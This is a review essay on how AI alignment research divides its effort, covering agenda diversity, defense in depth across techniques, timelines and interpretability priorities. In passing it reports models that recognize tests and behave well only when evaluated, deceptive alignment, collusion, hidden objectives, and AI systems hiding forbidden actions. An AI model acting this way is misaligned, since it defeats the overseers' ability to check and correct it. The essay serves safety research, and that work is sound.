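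Safety and ethics research are less separate than they appear from the headline figure of 83.1%, because 51% of the authors had papers that matched keywords from both fields. Combining the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) gives exactly 83.1% if these mixed authors are left out. If it was calculated that way, the headline figure measures how rarely authors at the two ends of the field work together directly and excludes the large group in between. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and it doesn't measure contact between alignment agendas such as interpretability and control.

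Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share research programs and conferences. Jha and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, with separate reviewers and conferences for the different aims. This separation would spare researchers from being judged by people who reject their goals, but it would also remove some of the few occasions when the groups meet. A single conference could get much of both benefits by assigning each paper to reviewers who share its aim.

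### What the Singapore Consensus agrees on

The most prominent attempt to state common priorities is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments in April 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The organizers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad agreement.

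The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because preventing harm has not been enough.

Casper and Mindermann leave out policy research and specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and they single out three urgent subjects: misuse, models that anyone can download and modify, and AI systems that undermine human oversight. They also consider methods for preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images fairly mature, and see getting companies to adopt them as a greater need than more research.

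But they then list roughly three dozen research priorities for policymakers, without ranking them or saying how much effort each deserves. Their priorities for preventing loss of control include better tests for models that can detect when they are being tested, readable records of a model's reasoning, ways to check AI overseers, and using AI systems without goals as safeguards. Two researchers could sign the document even if one would put 90% of the money into the first of these and the other would put 90% into the last.

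Getting so many people to agree probably required this, since contributors lose little by accepting someone else's priority and would resist the removal of their own. The document shows that competing companies and governments accept a wide range of work as worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that the field is converging, because its contributors never had to choose what to give up.

### Where the field is concentrated

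Alignment research is fragmented in its aims, but most researchers work on iterative alignment, interpretability or evaluations. Many of the other agendas on a list of 70 have only a handful of researchers, so the field's methods are less varied than they look on the list. Charitable funding is highly concentrated, though less so than in 2025.

The field may be most concentrated in the models it studies. Most of the large agendas work on language models, and many of their experiments use models from the same few companies. Two of the small agendas are meant for different kinds of AI. Brain-like AGI safety, with one to five people, is based on the assumption that powerful AI will learn in a way that resembles the human brain. High-actuation spaces, with up to ten people, is motivated by the worry that tools for examining today's neural networks won't work on systems built from different kinds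 of hardware.

If language models remain the basis of the most powerful AI, studying the same kind of system is efficient, because one team can easily check another's results or use its tools. But researchers with very different methods are then all relying on the assumption that future AI will be based on language models. If that assumption is wrong, much of the work on interpretability and evaluations could become less useful at the same time, and the few people working on alternatives would have to train many of the others.

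## The arguments for and against convergence in alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field's concentration on a few kinds of methods reflects good judgment or a premature consensus.

### The case for more variety

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, wouldn't bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but wanted more work on many of them. He argues that science usually advances through partly wrong ideas. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi also thinks that each researcher is good at noticing certain kinds of evidence, and that studying a problem from one angle brings diminishing returns. Because no one is good at noticing every kind of evidence, he thinks people in the field are wrong to ask which researcher they would most want ten copies of. But his historical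 examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, so we can't infer from them how many bad ideas a field must support to get one good one.

He has also argued against forcing a single paradigm on the field. If everyone tried to understand one basic concept, such as what makes something an agent, getting from there to a safe system might take decades. If everyone agreed on one precise definition of the alignment problem, they would have clear puzzles to solve, but possibly the wrong ones. He would let several paradigms coexist and ask anyone proposing a solution to state which AI systems they have in mind and what they mean by good behavior. This would be a modest kind of convergence, since everyone would describe their work in the same terms.

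AE Studio, a software consultancy that set up its own alignment team, uses a calculation to argue for variety. Suppose there are 100 neglected approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial. The chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%. On its website, the company still argues for variety, complaining that talent and funding concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas" and promising to try many approaches.

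The company admits that it assumes independence for simplicity, but its result depends on that assumption. Suppose the 100 approaches can work only if a shared assumption about future AI is true. If that has a 10% chance of being true, and each approach then has a 10% chance of being crucial, each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to 10%. The approaches also need people, and Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 work on this agenda. It says they prioritize methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which is a sensible way to find methods that companies will adopt but makes the approaches less independent of one another.

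Some funders also support a range of approaches. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants from the Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* extends the argument for diversity to AI agents that do research, claiming that they would benefit from working in diverse groups at least as much as people do. One of its main examples, the history of ulcer research, is weak support because that history is disputed.

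### The case for agreement

Some people who want more agreement want researchers to agree on statements such as "if this agenda succeeded, it would help to align a very capable system", without all working on the same agenda. In most sciences, experiments eventually force that kind of agreement. Alignment researchers can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so they may have to examine one another's assumptions deliberately. This takes time away from research, and if people defer too much to one respected critic, the field could drop a good approach. The Singapore Consensus provides only part of the agreement these people want, because its contributors accepted many topics as worthwhile without ranking them.

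Others see convergence on similar research as a good sign in itself. The usual source for this view is AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview with an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth said that people's views tend to become more similar the longer they stay in the field. Wentworth gave the example of three researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Paul Christiano and Wentworth, who had come from very different directions but were all "working on basically the same problem", how minds form abstract concepts. Wentworth called this convergent evolution.

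Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence for a research direction when they chose it more independently. Suppose there are ten possible directions, and each of three researchers has a 30% chance of choosing the best one, with the remaining 70% split equally among the other nine. If they choose independently and all agree, there is an 86% chance that they have chosen the best direction. If two of them followed the third, the chance is 30%.

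Wentworth's case lies in between. Wentworth had followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work for years and attended its 2019 summer program, but pointed out that plenty of people with similar exposure had not come to share its views. There is also a selection problem, because it is easy to find three researchers who agree in a large field. And if people who haven't converged just haven't thought far enough ahead, as Wentworth suggested, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the argument.

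Wentworth has since become much less happy with the field's actual convergence. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth calls the hope that the field would develop a good paradigm "basically dead" and argues that most researchers have converged on problems that are easy to make progress on, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. So Wentworth treats agreement as a good sign only among people who have faced the hardest parts of the problem.

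Wentworth's own research strategy now combines convergence with variety. *The Plan* (2025) describes a search for bottlenecks that many different alignment plans share. Its main candidate is natural abstraction. In a box of gas, for example, collisions quickly make each molecule's path unpredictable, and the only useful facts left are the number of molecules, their total energy and the size of the box. Any observer, human or not, would therefore have reason to think in those terms. If many human concepts are natural in this way, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI system.

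People with different plans have good reason to converge on a problem that is a bottleneck for many of them, because working on it is valuable whichever plan turns out best. But Wentworth dismisses as doomed several common plans that don't need a theory of abstraction, so natural abstraction is a shared bottleneck mainly among plans that Wentworth already takes seriously. One commenter objected that concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds work, in which case an AI system might not form them naturally.

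### Recognizing success

The models of divided labor mostly assume that researchers can tell when an approach works. Shimi's *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or try drugs against it.

Researchers can also produce bad behavior in today's models on purpose. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that researchers can use them to measure whether an alignment method succeeds or fails. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, values them as a testing ground. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but holds that the problem remains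 unsolved.

Much of the dispute over convergence depends on how far results from today's models apply to more capable ones. If they mostly do, alignment is much like other sciences, and researchers can test several methods and then agree on the best, as in Zollman's models. If they don't, more testing of the same kind could make everyone confident in a method that will fail on more capable models. The results should become more relevant as models approach the systems people worry about, unless those models also get better at recognizing tests.

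When tests are unreliable, adding approaches can help less than adding tests. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of really working, and a test passes every approach that works and 20% of those that don't. The field adopts one of the approaches that pass, if there are any:

| Approaches tried | Independent tests | Chance of adopting one that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 | 21% |
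| 10 | 2 | 34% |

Doubling the number of approaches hardly helps, because 94% of the time the field already has one that passes the test, and the one it adopts is usually wrong. Adding a second test helps much more, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. This favors variety in how researchers check methods, which people who argue about the number of agendas tend to overlook.

### Agendas that can be combined

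In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, finding the best method removes most of the reason to keep the others. That doesn't apply to alignment if developers can use several methods on the same system. Engineers call this defense in depth and use it in nuclear power plants, which have emergency systems in case normal operation fails.

Dung and Mai point out that not all methods fit together. Companies usually first train a language model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then adjust its behavior. Training on human or AI feedback fits easily into this process, as do methods that adjust a model's internal activity. Debate and iterated amplification instead assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behavior together. Scientist AI would need new architectures and training methods, so nobody knows yet whether developers could combine it with the others.

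A method that is incompatible with others can still be useful in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for instance, it would help to have a training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. This is a practical version of Feyerabend's argument for keeping alternatives. But even compatible methods compete for researchers and money, so the field still has to decide how many people should work on each one.

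### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Suppose a developer who relies on defense in depth has ten safeguards, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, and nine of them add no protection.

Even a small correlation between failures can make the calculated risk far too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten safeguards at once, and otherwise they fail independently, with each still having a 0.1 chance of failing overall. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than 10⁻¹⁰. Adding an eleventh safeguard that the same condition defeats would barely reduce this risk, while adding one that fails half the time, but independently of that condition, would halve it. This is why Dung and Mai think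 researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions.

They examine seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
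- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

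They then ask whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling or unable to bear its cost. AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good behavior, or several AI systems may collude. Emergent misalignment may occur, in which narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but generalize in dangerous ways. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable:

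| Technique | Cost | Ability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
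| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical weaknesses, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are also the cheapest and easiest to use with today's models, but a developer who combined them would still have no protection in five of the seven conditions. Bad generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the field's most pressing problems.

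They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalization is the only condition in which both would fail. But in five of the other six conditions, one of the two would fail, leaving the developer with a single safeguard. They also favor public funding for Scientist AI, because companies that paid for it themselves would probably lose ground to competitors.

Dung and Mai reasoned about each technique from the literature and did not measure how often any of them fails. A "yes" means only that failure has a non-negligible chance, so two techniques with the same answers could still fail in different cases. Some of their answers are also inconsistent. For example, they write that AI systems working on parts of a task under iterated amplification could deceive people or collude, but their summary table lists neither risk for that technique. They leave out control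 and safety evaluations, which they think could add useful layers of defense.

Some of the techniques with the fewest known weaknesses are also among the least tested. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on models that companies had trained in the usual way. Nobody has built an advanced system with iterated amplification, so researchers have had no chance to discover any unexpected problems with it. The similarity among the three feedback methods is the more reliable finding, because all three adjust a pretrained model using judgments of its behavior. Having a separate team for each would make the field look more varied than it is.

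### Rewards for visible progress

Competition for credit can spread researchers out only if credit goes to approaches that succeed. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes how credit could instead go to approaches that don't. In its example, Alice spends several months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob without any dishonesty by researchers or funders.

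Kitcher's model of prize-seekers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two agendas have chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of producing a result that impresses funders, regardless of how many people work on them. If researchers on the same agenda share its rewards equally, prize-seekers would split 90 to 10 between the two, even if the second agenda were more likely to solve the alignment problem. Competition would still keep some people on each agenda, but in proportion to its chance of impressing funders.

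Wentworth thinks companies make this worse, because the head of an AI company who wants to keep building will tend to favor whichever safety expert's views allow it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form a mostly separate community. Simulations of semi-isolated groups support some separation, but the simulated groups needed a few links to correct one another. Recruiting mainly from one discipline could also give the new community blind spots.

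One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what it criticizes is sensible, because researchers should prioritize problems they can make progress on, but accepted that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. Another found much of the essay insightful, but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great work by following them, without directly trying to solve the whole problem. A larger difficulty is that people disagree about which work is valuable. Wentworth cites debate as an easy problem that gets nobody closer to a solution, while Dung and Mai single it out as the only affordable technique that early deception may not defeat. A funder can't reward real progress over visible progress without first taking a side in disputes like this.

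There's a case for also funding careful work that fails. Alice learned why a problem is hard, and if she published that, the next person could build on it. In practice, she leaves the field with little to show for her work, and a funder may conclude that the problem isn't worth working on.

### Integrated alignment

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, want researchers to combine their methods while keeping them diverse. They see the field as divided mainly between behavioral methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and representational methods, which examine its internal activity. The two groups of researchers communicate little and use different terms. One reason is that many companies don't release the weights of their best models, so outsiders can study only the models' behavior.

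Reis and La Cava draw on immunology and computer security to propose that developers run both kinds of method together and interpret the results of each in light of the other. Their most important principle is "strategic diversity", meaning that the methods for detecting misalignment should differ from the methods for training the model. In their analogy, a cleaner turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects, most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner catches the rest. A health inspector who uses the same light will think the room is clean, but one with a flashlight will look under the sofas.

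The case for a second, independent test is that passing a check shows little if developers trained the model until it passed that kind of check. Reis and La Cava cite an experiment in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and one team succeeded by combining behavioral and representational methods. This shows that the combination can work, but one success can't show how much combining the methods adds.

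They admit that running many methods takes more computing power, makes the results harder to interpret and produces more false alarms. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, about 40% of harmless models will set off at least one false alarm. Independence makes it less likely that every detector misses a dangerous model, but more likely that at least one raises a false alarm. Developers would need a rule for how many alarms justify stopping.

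Under the proposal, researchers would share conferences, computing resources and open databases of known failures, as people who favor convergence want, but deliberately keep their methods different, as people who favor plurality want. They would not have to agree on which agenda is best. They would also explain their terms to one another, since Reis and La Cava doubt that everyone will adopt the same ones.

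Integration could still make the methods fail together. If every team tests its models against the same database of known failures, they may all miss the same unknown one. Reis and La Cava also want systems that correct misalignment as they find it, but repeated correction could teach a model to evade the detectors. Dung and Mai similarly worry that using representation engineering in training could teach a model to deceive more effectively. A developer could reduce this risk by never training against some of the detectors and having a separate team run them.

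## Whether short timelines justify concentrating effort

Keeping several alignment methods going takes time, and the field may not have much. If AI systems will match people at most intellectual work in three years, an agenda that needs fifteen can't help make those systems safe. Its researchers could instead work on something that might be ready in time, even if it is less likely to solve the whole problem. People can make this argument without thinking that the slow agenda is wrong.

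### Adding a deadline to Kitcher's model

Kitcher's model has no deadline. A simple way to add one, which is not in Kitcher's paper, is to let *k* fall with the time left. Suppose *k* is 0.01 times the number of years left, and there are again 100 researchers and two methods with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3. With ten years left, *k* is 0.1 and the best split is 53 to 47. With one year left, *k* is 0.01 and the best split is 85 to 15. Everyone should work on method I once *k* falls below about 0.007, which happens a little over eight months before the deadline.

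The best time to start concentrating effort on one method depends on the assumed speed of both methods. If both were ten times slower, everyone should move to method I almost seven years before the deadline. The size of the field matters just as much, because twice as many people can do the same work in half the time.

### Being undecided when time runs out

In Kitcher's comparison of rival theories, a deadline lowers *p*, the probability that the true theory overcomes its problems in time. Suppose the theories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and that having had everyone work on the true theory is worth 1 and on the false one −1. Putting everyone on the likelier theory then has an expected value of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. Dividing researchers between the theories has an expected value of *p* × *u*₂, where *u*₂ is the value of settling the dispute that way. If *p* is 0.5, dividing is better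 when *u*₂ is more than 0.2. If the deadline is so close that *p* is only 0.1, *u*₂ would have to be more than 1, which the model rules out.

In these numbers, a wrong bet loses only as much as a right one gains. Suppose it loses 3 instead. Putting everyone on the likelier theory is then worth 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8, while dividing is still worth at least zero, because Kitcher gives an unresolved dispute a value of zero. But if a dispute still unresolved at the deadline also loses 3, dividing is worth 0.5*u*₂ − 1.5, which is at most −1. Concentrating is then better, because it picks the true theory 55% of the time, while dividing settles the dispute only 50% of the time.

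With *u*₂ at 0.5, dividing is better as long as the loss from being undecided is less than 2.1, or 70% of the loss from being wrong. In alignment, the loss from being undecided depends on what AI developers would do. If they would release a powerful system whether or not researchers agreed that it was safe, being undecided could be nearly as bad as being wrong. If they would hold it back or restrict it, the dispute would serve as a warning that they would not get from a field that had confidently agreed on the wrong theory.

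### When nobody knows the deadline

Both calculations assume that researchers know how much time they have. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to be three or ten years away. Method II produces nothing in its first five years, however many people work on it, and after that it is as fast as method I. With the same 100 people and the same ceilings, four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Chance of success if the deadline is in 3 years | If it is in 10 years |
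|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on method I | 57% | 60% |
| 65 people on method I and 35 on method II throughout | 51% | 85% |
| Five people start method II now, and 70 more join after five years | 57% | 89% |
| Five people start method II after three years, and everyone joins after five more | 57% | 86% |

The 65–35 split is the best permanent one, but a small team that others can join later does better. Starting the team now loses about half a percentage point if the deadline is short and gains 29 points if it is long. Waiting three years to start would lose little of that gain, but only because everyone in the example can change methods instantly. Where retraining is slow, as Viola argues it often is, waiting would lose more of it.

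Uncertainty about timelines is therefore a good reason to keep small teams on slow agendas, if small teams can make progress on them. It doesn't justify keeping a team on every agenda, because five people on each of the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's review would take 350 people, nearly half the field if it has 750.

Researchers might also plan for an unlikely deadline because their work could do more good if that deadline proved correct. People sometimes make this argument for short timelines, saying the danger would be greater and fewer people would be prepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, examines the argument using scenarios in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

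The note values work to prevent an AI takeover as the reduction in takeover risk times the value of a future without a takeover. Two researchers separately estimated the value of that future. One put it at 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for the 2035 scenario, and the other at 0.044 and 0.068. By these estimates, such a future is worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario, mainly because a fast transition in 2027 is more likely to leave a few people with nearly all the power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

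Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work immediately probably meet this condition. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organizations and researchers take years to develop. The two sets of estimates differ about fivefold for 2027, and both researchers say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day. But the advice doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. It suggests dividing labor by deadline, with experienced researchers doing urgent work while funders build up the slower agendas.

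### What interpretability teams have done

Interpretability teams at two AI companies have shifted toward work that produces results sooner. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks. The team now starts from a problem it expects in future systems and looks for a "proxy task", a related problem it can test on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether an open-ended project is promising.

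The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly on alignment tests but had become much better at recognizing them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity related to being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had partly repaired a broken test while understanding very little of what happened inside the model.

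Short timelines only partly explain the change. Google DeepMind particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, but would want quick feedback even if the most powerful systems were 20 years away. The team had also been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into parts that people can interpret. The team made these parts reproduce the original activity more accurately, but Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they learned little in the first half of 2024. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected concepts, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing concepts researchers already had in mind.

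Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now concentrates more on research that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. These needs exist now, so the case for this work doesn't depend on a forecast about timelines.

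In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. They trained one language model to put a pattern of activity into words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

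The tool's makers warn that it could also describe thoughts that aren't in the activity. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* uses this as an example of what the field may lose. Under the new approach, studying a model's internals has to compete on practical tasks with methods that take less work, so projects that improve understanding without improving a score may not survive. Google DeepMind says that reverse-engineering should remain "one bet among several" and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But the free-rider problem remains, because every team could say this while leaving that research to others.

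There is already some reason to revisit the ambitious agenda. Many researchers came to believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts together, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers misread the evidence. In the image model used in much of the early research, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the model's design, and no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% were.

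Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and interpreting single neurons is still far from understanding a whole model. If the hypothesis is right, two companies reduced their work on the ambitious agenda at about the time its prospects improved. The damage should be limited as long as others continue. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the newer approach, compared with several hundred in interpretability overall, though this estimate predates Anthropic's announcement.

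### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could do much of the work that people don't have time for. If they made each researcher ten times as productive, a one-year deadline in the extended model would be equivalent to a ten-year deadline without them, and a nearly even split would be best again.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends agendas that people have no hope of finishing themselves, on the grounds that AI systems might continue them. Even a very incomplete theory gives people something specific to ask AI systems to develop. Without it, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgment about what to study. The argument applies mainly to agent foundations and similar theoretical work, since control and interpretability may be useful soon anyway. On this view, short timelines are a reason to work on slow ideas now, so that they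 are clear enough to hand over.

One reader replied that a half-finished theory is better than nothing, but that short timelines make such work perhaps ten times less useful because the same people could do something urgent instead. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the objection is sound. A flawed theory could also lead AI systems in the wrong direction.

Readers also disagreed about who would put the AI systems to work on these theories. One thought company leaders may assign their AI agents to agendas they already respect, in which case researchers on unpopular agendas should try to make their work credible to those leaders. Another thought researchers didn't need the leaders' support because anyone can use publicly available models. That is true only while companies keep selling access to their best models and leave enough computing power for outsiders.

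The hardest problem is that people would be trusting AI systems to work out how to make AI systems trustworthy. One reader concluded that researchers should prioritize ways of checking an approach before they hand it over to AI systems. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but not whether its definitions capture what people care about, so human researchers could usefully spend the remaining time on the definitions.

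If AI will make software engineering cheap, people can also postpone research that needs a lot of it. But they should start early on work that takes years no matter how much labor is available. One reader's example is aging research, where scientists have to follow slow changes in the body.

More labor doesn't ensure more variety, since similar AI agents may all choose the same approach. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that asking a model to criticize its own work isn't enough, because the critic will generally have the same gaps in its training data. It describes three ways to make a group of AI agents more varied:

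- Make each agent's choices more random.
- Tell the agents to reason from different perspectives, such as those of an economist and a political theorist.
- Use models with different training data or designs.

The third should do the most to prevent shared errors. In Hodel and West's experiment with models trained on their own output, using several separately trained models helped more than making the output more random.

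The single model led early in that experiment, but this may not favor using one model when the deadline is near, because a short deadline need not mean few rounds. AI agents could build on one another's results hundreds of times in a year. They could also explore many approaches at once, so variety would take computing power instead of years. This makes it easier to keep several agendas going, but somebody still has to choose different models and give them different problems.

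### Slowing development to gain time

The deadline also depends on what AI companies and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

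Even a short delay can matter more than a better division of labor. With one year left in the extended model, dividing researchers well instead of putting everyone on method I adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success. Another 90 days would add about six points, and an extra year about 20.

These gains depend on alignment research continuing at full speed. If AI systems do much of that research, slower progress in AI could slow alignment research too. A rule that delayed only using a new model to build its successor would avoid much of this problem, since safety researchers could use the model during the delay.

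Amodei wants people to make "wise use of the time we gain", but which use is wise depends on whether today's methods will be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is right, researchers should spend much of the extra time making the leading methods reliable. If those methods will fail on more capable systems, researchers would do better to spend the time on slower alternatives. Rules that let someone hold back a system while researchers still disagree about its safety would also make that disagreement less dangerous, which would strengthen the case for dividing researchers among different approaches.
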